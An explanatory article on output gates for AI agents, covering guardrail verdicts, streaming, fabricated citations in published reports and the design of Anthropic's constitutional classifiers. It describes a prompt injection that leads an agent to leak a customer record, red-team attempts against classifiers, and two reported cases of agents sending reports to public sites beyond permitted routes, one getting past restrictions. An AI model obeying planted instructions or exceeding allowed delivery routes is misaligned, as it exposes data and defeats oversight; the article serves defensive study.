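# Output gating for AI agents: checking reports before delivery, in interactive and unattended runs

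## What is an output gate, and where does it sit in an agent's run?

An output gate is a check that runs on an AI agent's finished work before anyone receives it and determines what happens to that work. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a folder of files or a command line. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions, and includes guardrails in the instructions. An agent can fail to follow an instruction, such as one to quote its sources accurately, but a gate is separate software, often a second model, and runs whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

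Gates check for two kinds of fault. A safety gate checks for harmful or forbidden content, leaked data or an unsafe destination. A quality gate checks for errors, unsupported claims, omissions or failure to do the task.

### One research task, from request to delivery

Nowicki and Bhat (2026) asked an agent for a one-page brief on whether public fast chargers for electric cars make money in the United States. *Outcomes*, their tutorial for developers published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows what happened.

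A run starts by turning the user's request into a plan. OpenAI's *Deep research* describes how, in ChatGPT's research feature, one model asks the user clarifying questions and then rewrites the answers into a detailed prompt. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists the two models covered by that guide for shutdown in 2026, but the sequence is a common one. The agent then searches, opens pages, looks for relevant passages and perhaps runs some code, and it uses each result to decide what to do next. In Nowicki and Bhat's run, the agent made 18 searches and page fetches before it wrote anything. A long research run can take tens of minutes.

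The agent then writes a draft. In the simplest products, this is also the final text, because no step returns it for revision. OpenAI's research models return a message with inline citations, each recording a web address, a title and the passage it supports. The message comes with a trace, which records the agent's tool calls, the pages it opened and the results it received. OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API* explains that developers can inspect this trace step by step. Finally, the application delivers the text by showing it to a user, emailing it or saving it where another program will pick it up.

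Checks can act at three points along this line.

An input check examines the request before the agent starts work, or just as it starts. It receives only the request, so it can stop a customer-support agent from doing somebody's homework, but it can't check what the agent later finds or writes.

An action check reviews a single step before the agent runs it. In an example from OpenAI's research guide, an agent reads a customer's record from a company's internal database, then searches the web for background. One page it opens contains an invisible instruction to put the whole record into its next search query. If the agent obeys, it sends the customer's name and email address outside the company. The guide suggests a monitor that receives the proposed tool call and returns "block" or "allow" with a reason of a few words. An output gate would run too late to prevent this leak, because the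 data leaves before a report exists, and the report may show no sign of it.

An output gate sits between an agent's final text and its delivery. Gates differ in the information and tools their developers give them. Some receive only the text, so they can detect a missing citation but can't check whether the agent opened the pages it cited. Nowicki and Bhat's grader receives the brief and a list of criteria, and it can open cited pages because it has the same tools as the writer, but it can't see the writer's reasoning. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers a grader that can also reason over the full transcript.

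### Five verdicts

A gate that has finished its check can do one of five things:

- deliver the work as it stands;
- redact or edit it, and deliver the changed version;
- return it to the agent for revision, preferably with reasons;
- hold it, so that nobody receives it for now;
- pass it to a person, who decides.

A safety gate can check a report's links, for example. A web address can contain private data, and following the link or loading an image from it sends that data to the site's owner. OpenAI's research guide therefore advises developers to screen the links in a report before passing them to users. A gate that removes a suspicious link and delivers the rest of the report has given the second verdict. It needs the report's text and a rule for identifying suspicious addresses, but it doesn't need to judge the report's quality.

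The charging brief shows how a quality gate works. The request listed seven topics, and the grader's criteria defined what counted as covering each one. For the finances of a named charging company, the grader could accept only a figure from the company's own annual or quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. The grader also had to open every cited page, search it for the quoted words and judge whether they supported the claim.

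The first draft covered five of the seven topics. It discussed the fees that utilities charge for peak demand without giving a number, and it cited a news site for one company's loss. The grader returned it. The second draft cited a document on the regulator's website, but the grader returned that too because the document was a press release the company had filed there. The third draft passed, just under 13 minutes after the start. Every quotation in the first draft was genuine. The gate caught thin coverage and a weak source, which a search for dangerous content would have missed. The example explains the mechanism well, but it is one run chosen by the company that sells the product, so it gives little evidence of how often such a grader is right.

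Some products divide the verdicts differently. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the reference page for the same feature, lists five results. "Satisfied" ends the loop, and "needs revision" starts another round. "Failed" means the criteria do not fit the work, and "interrupted" means someone stopped the session. "Max iterations reached" means the agent has used all its rounds (three by default, twenty at most) and the work still has not passed. No further evaluation follows, but the draft remains in the output folder, so the developer has to write code that checks the result and either delivers or withholds the unapproved report.

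### A tripwire and a pause

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, includes a very simple output gate, which OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes in three steps. A guardrail function receives the agent's output. It runs the developer's test and returns a result that includes a true-or-false "tripwire" value. If the value is true, the SDK throws an exception, an error that interrupts the program, and the run halts. In the documentation's example, the test is a second agent that checks whether a support agent's reply contains any mathematics.

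An output guardrail's tripwire either lets the run continue or stops it with an exception. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also recommends output guardrails for redaction, but the tripwire doesn't redact text itself. The developer has to write code that catches the exception and then cuts the offending passage, sends the draft back or files it for someone to read.

When several agents work in a chain, the SDK runs input guardrails only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final output, so agents in the middle have neither. Developers can attach separate guardrails to the tools they define themselves, but these do not cover OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in command line. By default, input guardrails run at the same time as the agent, so it may already have used some tools by the time a guardrail trips.

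In the same kit, a tripwire ends the run, but a request for human approval only suspends it. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the procedure. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under some condition. When the agent tries to use that tool, the SDK does not execute the call. It records a pending request, pauses the run and gives the application a saved copy of the run's state. Once somebody approves or rejects the request, the application resumes the same run from where it stopped. This may be long afterwards, since the application can keep the saved state in a database. After a rejection, the agent receives a message saying so and can carry on with something else.

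These approvals apply to tool calls, not to finished text. A developer who wants a person to read each report before it is delivered can make delivery a tool, such as one that sends an email, and require approval for it.

Any of these checks can break down, for example because its model is unavailable or the reviewer never answers. A check fails open if it then lets the output pass, and fails closed if it holds the output. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, according to its 2025 documentation, let the run continue by default when a guardrail could not execute, for instance because of a wrong model name. The documentation called this "fail-safe", although it is failing open. A stricter setting raised an exception instead. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed when a review times out.

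### Runs with and without a user

In an interactive run, a user is present and can answer questions. In an unattended run, which products also call autonomous, headless or non-interactive, nobody is there to answer. The same research model can work either way. In ChatGPT, the user gets clarifying questions before the research begins. When a developer calls the model through OpenAI's API, it skips the questions unless the developer adds them and, in OpenAI's words, "simply starts researching".

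The five verdicts do not all work the same way in an unattended run. When a user is present, passing a doubtful report to a person may take a few seconds. When no one is present, it means holding the report until someone is available. Products handle this in various ways, and some leave out human approval for certain actions. OpenAI's research models do not support human approval of calls to a company's connected data sources, on the grounds that searching and fetching only read data. That reasoning seems a little weak, since the same guide warns that a malicious data source could contain instructions to include customer information in the agent's next search.

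### Counting a gate's mistakes

A gate can block acceptable work or let bad work through, and four numbers describe how often it does so. Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive and 20 of them are bad. For realistic error rates, borrow from Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, who built a classifier for harmful text (a classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, here "allow" or "block"). Their largest version missed 4.9% of the unsafe responses in one test set and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the harmless ones in another. Rounded to whole reports, that gives:

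| | Gate blocks | Gate delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bad reports | 19 | 1 |
| 980 acceptable reports | 44 | 936 |

The false negative rate is the share of bad reports that the gate lets through, here 1 in 20, or 5%. Recall is the share of bad reports that it catches, 95%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable reports that it blocks, 44 out of 980, or about 4.5%. Precision is the share of blocked reports that are bad. The gate blocked 63 reports and 19 of them were bad, so precision is only 30%.

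About seven in ten of the reports this gate stops are fine, even though it catches nearly all the bad ones. Acceptable reports outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even a small false positive rate stops more good reports than bad ones. If half of the 1,000 reports were bad, the same gate with the same recall would have a precision of about 95%. Recall alone is therefore not enough to predict how many good reports a gate will stop. The borrowed rates also need some caution, because Kavumba and colleagues measured them on responses to single prompts, not on research reports. They took the false positive rate from harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones, which is a hard test.

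### When the reader has already started reading

All of this assumes that the gate finishes checking before the reader starts reading. Chat products, however, often stream their text, showing each piece as the model writes it, because people dislike waiting. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests in which the first words appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without.

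A final check fits badly with streaming. Holding the text back until the check is done loses the speed. Sending it at once leaves what Kavumba and colleagues call an "exposure window", when the user may already have read text the check was meant to stop. In 2025, OpenAI's Guardrails library held text back by default, and *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of its documentation, warned that with streaming, forbidden content "may briefly appear".

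A compromise is to check the text in chunks, and some classifiers judge it as it streams. By default, the system described in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream stops with an error, but the user keeps what has already arrived. Another setting holds each chunk until it passes. This helps a safety gate but does much less for a quality gate, because nobody can tell from the third paragraph of a brief whether the brief will cover all seven topics.

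Some products leave the problem with the developer. Portkey, whose software sits between applications and models, describes its checks on streamed output as informational only, so the application receives the result and the developer must decide how to handle it. *Output Guardrail*, a page in the documentation for Agno, another kit for building agents, warns that its final check neither retracts streamed text nor erases rejected text from stored runs, so a rejected report can stay on a server.

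The conflict between checking output and delivering it quickly is milder for research reports than for chat. A three-second delay matters to someone watching a cursor, but hardly at all to someone who has waited twenty minutes for a report or asked for it overnight. A developer can therefore hold the whole report until the gate has finished checking it.

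## What goes wrong when a report is delivered unchecked?

An unchecked report can contain false statements or invented sources, include harmful or confidential material, or be sent to the wrong place. Nearly all the well-documented cases involve false content. In most of them, people were responsible for the report, apparently used an AI tool for part of the work, and published without properly checking the tool's output. These cases are good evidence of what happens when nobody verifies a document, but poor evidence about agents that run unattended.

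### Invented sources in official reports

South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later. Nozulela (2026) reports in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* that the Cabinet had already approved the text. The news site News24 then discovered that several academic journals cited in it did not exist, according to Mzekandaba (2026) in *Malatsi withdraws SA’s draft national AI policy*. iAfrica reports that the civil rights group Article One counted at least six invented sources among the 67 in the bibliography.

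African Insider reports that the department responsible at first said the errors did not affect the policy's substance, but the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole document and promised consequences for the people in charge of drafting and quality assurance. In a statement printed by TimesLIVE (2026), he called unverified AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation". This was an inference from the errors rather than an admission by whoever compiled the list. One person with a search engine could probably have checked all 67 sources in a day.

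Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department is the best documented of these cases, because the government later released the correspondence. The department had hired Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The report, dated July 2025, credited Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote, cited an article by Carolyn Adams that does not seem to exist, and gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Paoli (2025) reports in Fortune that it also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. A welfare academic noticed the faulty references and alerted a journalist at the Australian Financial Review, who raised them with the department and Deloitte in August.

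In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) admitted that its staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, they gave the tool their source list, the draft citations and a style guide. By this account, the errors entered at a step that most people would regard as clerical. Staff reviewed the output, which "corrected some errors" but missed others. In October, the firm's chief executive apologised in a letter to the head of the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two accounts do not fit together very well, but in both, Deloitte had a review process that did not stop the report.

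Tania Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling her department that AI had caused them. She asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, and the department confirmed to CFO Dive a refund of over A$97,000 on a contract worth about A$440,000. (iAfrica gives the refund as $290,000, which is roughly the value of the whole contract in US dollars.) Deloitte supplied a corrected report in September and stood by its findings. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) carries a note of further corrections in February 2026, so the report was corrected at least twice after publication.

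A second Deloitte report came under suspicion within weeks. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, published by the Canadian news site The Independent, identifies at least four citations in a 526-page health staffing plan that do not, or appear not to, exist. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte Canada nearly C$1.6 million for the plan. One citation credited Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing, with a study of what it costs to retain rural nurses. She told The Independent that her team had never done such an analysis and had never had the financial data for one. Another citation linked to a page on the journal's website that held an article on a different subject.

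The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* reports that Deloitte admits it "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations. The firm denies that AI wrote the report and stands by the recommendations. That defence seems weak for some of the claims, because the report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from made-up papers (Fortune, 2025). A reader who learns that the papers do not exist no longer has the stated reason to believe those conclusions.

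The province responded by changing its contracts. The Canadian Press reports in *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) that the original contract had no clause on AI. Bidders must now declare whether and how they intend to use it, and the province can audit that use. This helps establish who is responsible, but declaring AI use does not ensure that anyone checks the references.

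The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published two faulty reports in the autumn of 2025. One was its yearly threat survey, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, where Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) explain that footnotes cite primary sources where possible to substantiate the agency's assessments. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, thought some passages in the reports sounded odd, so they clicked on the links and found that many led nowhere. According to the magazine Der Spiegel, as cited in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were wrong.

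Some of the dead links looked more like guesses than pages that had moved. One supposed Microsoft address contained "APT29", a common name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft itself calls Midnight Blizzard. ENISA admitted the errors and said it had used AI, but only for "minor editorial revisions". That is plausible, since Deloitte's errors in Australia also came from a formatting job. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said one click would have been enough for the agency to check.

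### Real sources that do not support the claim

Dietrich's remark holds for a source that does not exist, but less well for an October 2025 report by KPMG, another large accounting firm, about companies that use AI agents to serve their customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines each of the report's 45 citations. Five pointed accurately to a real source, 28 had a reworded title or some false component, and 12 were too vague to trace.

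GPTZero sells tools that detect AI-written text and invented citations, so it profits from findings like these. It also counts a reworded title as a hallucination, which is a strict standard. GPTZero is more cautious in its table than in its summary, labeling 16 of the 28 altered citations "hallucination" and the other 12 "unsure."

But the Financial Times verified the errors, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. The bank UBS told the newspaper that KPMG's account of its AI systems was "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways called a similar passage "not accurate". The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says that Britain's National Health Service and Transport for London also disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG withdrew the report and began reviewing how it came to publish it. GPTZero inferred the use of AI from the pattern of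 mistakes, because a human author would be unlikely to reword nearly every title or put an article's topic in the place of its author.

GPTZero could match 33 of the citations to a source, and it also checked whether each source supported the report's claim. Twelve did, seven did in part and 14 did not. One citation for a railway's AI agents led to a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. Another led to an article about a telephone company whose "agents" were human employees.

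The accuracy of a citation was a poor guide to whether its source supported the claim. Of the five citations that accurately identified a real source, only one fully supported what KPMG had written, while 11 of the 28 altered citations led to a source that did. A gate that checks only whether each source exists would have blocked some supported claims and passed others that were not fully supported. To catch the latter, it would have to open each source and compare it with the claim, as the grader did for the brief on electric-car chargers.

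Checks before delivery could have caught most of the errors in all five cases. These checks required no secret information or unusual skill, and the authors and their reviewers had weeks or months to do them.

### How common are invented references?

Scandals like these don't show how often reports go wrong, because nobody knows how many sound reports appeared in the same period. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues came closer to a rate by auditing 2,471,758 biomedical papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a public archive. The papers were dated from January 2023 to mid-February 2026, and the audit was published as a letter in The Lancet in May 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), the papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to a single record in the PubMed index.

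CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how Topaz and colleagues checked for fabricated references. Their software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. Where the two disagreed, filters removed likely false alarms, and the software searched four databases for the remaining references. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

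They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About nine in ten of those papers had only one or two. The system's precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms. The growth is steep. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference:

| Period | Papers affected |
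|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

The audit cannot establish the cause. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, also invent references. Still, the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have been published. Practical Neurology lists further limits, including that Topaz and colleagues estimated precision but not recall and left out references without an identifier. An invented reference may well lack one, so the true figure is probably higher.

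These references had passed peer review, which is a check before delivery. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz recalls that an AI tool he was using to polish his own paper inserted a fake citation. It got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

At a rate of one paper in 277, most of the papers stopped by the gate from the earlier example would have no fabricated reference. Among 27,700 papers, it would catch 95 of the 100 that have one and wrongly stop about 1,240 others. The audit did not measure reports by AI agents, which may have a quite different rate.

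Courts have a similar problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases in which somebody relied on material invented by AI, often a citation to a judgment that does not exist. He has said that the numbers have levelled off, while the rate in biomedical papers was still rising at the start of 2026. Lawyers have opponents who gain by checking their citations, but most consulting reports have no such reader. The database includes only inventions that somebody noticed, though, so a steady count might mean that lawyers have become more careful or only that fewer cases get recorded.

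### Harmful or confidential content

Documented cases of a finished report that disclosed confidential data or contained dangerous material are much harder to find. OpenAI's story of the leaked customer record, for example, is a hypothetical written for developers.

This does not show that such leaks are rare. Anyone can check whether a book exists and announce that it was invented, but often only the owner of confidential data can recognise it in somebody else's report, and the owner has good reasons to keep quiet. The closest documented case is a near miss at Anthropic, in which the danger came from where the report was going.

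### Delivery to the wrong place

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude, working as an agent inside the company, tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier serving as an action check blocked the attempt, and the system prompted the user to decide what to do next.

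Nothing leaked, and a person was available to answer. The story comes from Anthropic, which sells the classifier, in a promotional post that gives no details of what the report contained. It is still useful because the check had to know where the report was going. The report may have been fine as an internal document, so an output gate that read only the text might well have passed it. Anthropic has also given the classifier rules on where sensitive information may go, and the classifier now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted.

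At OpenAI, a report reached the wrong place. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, relays one of the failures. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the task's own instructions instead and got past its restrictions to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

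The harm was probably small, since the task's instructions called for public posting anyway. This is the clearest case here of a failure by an agent rather than by people who neglected to check its work. A rule allowing delivery only to Slack would have forbidden the upload. But a gate on the Slack channel would not have caught it, because the model sent the report by another route. An output gate can stop a misdirected report only if every route out of the system passes through it.

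## How does a safety gate decide whether to block an output?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's safety gates, designed to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. While the model is still writing, the gate scores how likely the exchange, meaning the user's prompt and the model's response, is to be harmful. It stops the response if the score passes a threshold.

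All the researchers work at Anthropic, so the company was measuring its own product, and the measurements come from conversations rather than research reports. Cunningham and colleagues did present the paper at ICLR, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

The method introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that sorts subjects into harmful and harmless. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, buying or purifying restricted chemicals is harmful, while explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications is harmless. The harmless list matters as much as the harmful one because without it the classifier would block too many innocent questions about chemistry.

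The developers then have a language model without safety training write training examples, which consist of questions on every subject in the rules and both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software paraphrases and translates the examples to produce more of them, and the developers add ordinary, harmless text from contractors. Finally, they train a fairly small language model on the whole collection until it can tell harmful text from harmless text.

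The developers can cover a new danger by writing new rules and repeating the process, without collecting real cases of misuse. But the classifier learns from invented conversations, which may not look much like real ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. The rules also don't cover whether an answer is true, so a false but harmless report passes.

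### Why the gate needs the question

The 2025 version used two classifiers, one that received only the prompt and one that received only the response. This is a handicap because the meaning of an answer often depends on the question. For example, "Simmer it for four hours, then strain it" could come from a recipe for chicken stock or from instructions for making something dangerous.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It checks the prompt before the model answers, then checks the response in small batches as the model writes, each time together with the conversation so far.

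The researchers compared the two designs by paying people to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The old design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, slightly less than half the rate. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because the two designs guarded different Claude models and two failures are very few, but the result is what one would expect from showing the classifier the half of the conversation it had been missing.

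The improvement increased the compute needed to run the gate by about 50%, because a larger model now checked responses as well as prompts.

### A cheap probe and a stronger classifier

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues screen exchanges with a very lightweight check first and run the classifier only on those that look suspicious.

The check that takes little computation is a linear probe. As Claude processes text, each layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model has to compute anyway. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get one score for each token (a word or part of a word). For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about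 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

One odd word can produce a high score, so the probe uses a running average over recent tokens. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to score those sentences as harmful too. The training loss therefore weights each token by the exponential of its averaged score. A token with a score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still carries a heavy penalty, which suits a gate that stops the whole response at the first alarm.

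When the probe's score passes its own threshold, the system sends the exchange to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so zero means an even chance of harm and a positive score means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, or a probability of about 88%, and the classifier gives it −3, or about 5%. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. Whether the system blocks this exchange depends on the threshold. For most of their tests, the researchers set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT.

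The probe's score is still useful after a stronger classifier has given its own, because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe and the classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the best weights for that comparison on the same data they used to test it, which makes the combination look somewhat better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

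### The arithmetic of a two-stage check

Anthropic tried the combined system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025, in a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system runs alongside the live product without affecting what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. For a million exchanges, that gives:

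| Result | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Probe lets the exchange through | 945,000 |
| Probe escalates it, and the combined score clears it | 54,500 |
| Probe escalates it, and the combined score blocks it | 500 |

The system clears more than 99% of what the probe escalates. If the probe blocked exchanges by itself at the same threshold, users would see 110 times as many refusals. A false alarm from the probe uses only a little computing, so the developers can make it very sensitive.

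Suppose running the classifier on one exchange takes 1 unit of compute and running the probe takes none. The design with the probe then uses an average of 0.055 units per exchange. An earlier two-stage design used a small language model instead of the probe. That model used about a third as much compute as the main classifier, ran on every exchange and escalated about 10% of them, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. This is about eight times as much as the design with the probe, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The small model accounted for 77% of the older design's compute, so it was the obvious part to replace.

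A two-stage check pays for this in recall, because the classifier never gets a chance to catch what the probe misses. If a probe escalated 98% of harmful exchanges and the next stage blocked 95% of those, the system would catch only 93% of them. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many refusals were mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused, including harmful ones. The false positive rate could therefore be lower than 0.05%, but precision could still be poor. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, a million queries would include 100 harmful ones and produce 500 refusals, so at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes.

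### Four designs compared

Cunningham and colleagues give the same three measurements for each design they tried. Compute is the amount of computation the gate itself uses, with the old design set at 100.

| Design | Compute | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.01871 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.00885 |
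| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.00505 |

The most convincing result is that the final design needs less than a fortieth of the computing of the single exchange classifier. It refuses slightly more real traffic than the two designs before it, although those figures come from different periods.

The four rates in the last column are imprecise because they rest on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 failures. If the final design were as weak as the one before it, its 198,000 attack attempts would have produced about 1.7 failures on average, so a single failure is weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence for judging question and answer together is stronger. The three designs that do so had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. That comparison is also imperfect, because the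 researchers changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through.

In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack on the final design got answers to all eight questions at half the usual detail. This is encouraging, but nobody in the previous design's bounty programme managed it either, and experts outside that programme still found attacks that worked across most questions, using automated tools and considerable effort.

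### How much better is it than the 2025 version?

The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested was too strict for normal use because it refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. Their improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the cost if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

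Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. This comparison is rather favorable to the new system. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own copy of the old design, it refused just 0.073% of traffic, and the new system's refusals were about a third lower than that. The 0.38% comes from Sharma and colleagues, who measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The rules in that test covered only chemical weapons. With the broader set of rules, their false positive rate was about 1.74%.

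One of the 2025 failures came from a software error in the program around the classifier. The classifier correctly flagged a response, but the error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterward, which made the reported attack seem successful. Developers who build on Claude can make a similar mistake.

### What the receiving program gets

Programs call Claude's API over HTTP, and every reply carries a status code. A code of 200 means that the request succeeded, while codes in the 400s and 500s indicate errors. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request also returns 200. The reply shows the block in its stop reason, a field that records why the model stopped writing, which is "refusal" instead of the usual "end_turn".

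If the classifier blocks the request before Claude writes anything, the reply contains no text. If it blocks partway through, the program may already have received several paragraphs. Anthropic tells developers to treat that text as incomplete and discard it.

The reply usually gives a category as well. In September 2025, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* showed only the stop reason. The current categories are much broader than the weapons in the paper and include cyberattacks, dangerous biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to copy Claude's private reasoning, and a general category for other harms. Anthropic warns that legitimate work in most of these areas can also trigger a block.

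Research agents are particularly exposed to refusals of innocent requests, because a page they open along the way can trigger one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and files.

### How an empty report gets delivered

A company might have an agent write a report on newly discovered software flaws every night. A script sends the request and waits for the reply. If the status code is 200, the script saves the text and emails it to the security team.

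One night the classifier blocks the request before Claude writes anything. The script receives an HTTP 200 status, finds no text, saves an empty file and emails it. The company's monitoring counts HTTP errors, so it records a successful run. The next night the classifier blocks the output halfway through, and the team receives a report on four flaws instead of nine. The partial report is worse because it can look complete if it happens to stop at the end of a paragraph, while an empty file is obviously wrong.

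A sample function in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* would make this mistake. It is supposed to return a complete response, so it asks Claude to continue whenever the text hits the length limit. For any other stop reason, it returns whatever text it has collected. After a refusal, that would be an empty or unfinished string with no warning. The same page explains refusals and includes an example that handles them correctly, but a developer in a hurry may copy only the first function that seems to fit.

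Other parts of Anthropic's platform report refusals differently. The table includes Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents, and the Agent SDK, its kit for building them.

| Where the refusal happens | What the program receives | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | Code 200, with no text or part of it | Stop reason |
| Batch of requests | A result marked "succeeded" | Stop reason inside each result |
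| Managed Agents | An idle session, sometimes with the stop reason "end_turn" | Stop reason and the separate refusal details |
| Agent SDK | A result that can be marked "success" | Stop reason on the result |
| Claude itself declines | Ordinary text | The text |

The Managed Agents case is the most awkward because neither of the two fields is reliable by itself. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* therefore advises developers to treat a turn as refused if either field gives "refusal". In the last case, no classifier has acted and the model has written the refusal as ordinary text. No status field will show it, so detecting it requires examining the text. Invalid input is easy to detect because the API returns an error in the 400s, which ordinary monitoring will catch.

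### Falling back to another model

A job can often continue after a block by sending the same request to another Claude model, because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do.

In Claude's own apps, this switch happens automatically unless the user turns it off, and a notice names the model that answered. Through the API, developers have to ask for it. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, they had to name a fallback model themselves. On 24 July, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic added a "default" setting that picks a model based on the category of the refusal. The feature is in beta and works with most of the newer models, but not with Claude Haiku 5.5 or batches, for which developers have to code the retry themselves.

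A fallback can fail. Some categories have no recommended substitute, and if the fallback model has reached its usage limit, the program gets the original refusal back. The fallback setting also doesn't apply to model calls made by an agent's tools, so a helper agent can be refused and return nothing. The main agent may then write the report without that part and finish with a normal "end_turn", so checking only the last reply would miss the gap.

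Even when the fallback model succeeds, the report may have been written by two models, one of them probably less capable. This happens when a program streams the text and the block comes partway through, because the fallback model continues from the partial text. Without streaming, the fallback model starts from the beginning. In both cases the reply includes a record of the switch, but in an unattended run nobody will know about it unless the program saves that record with the report.

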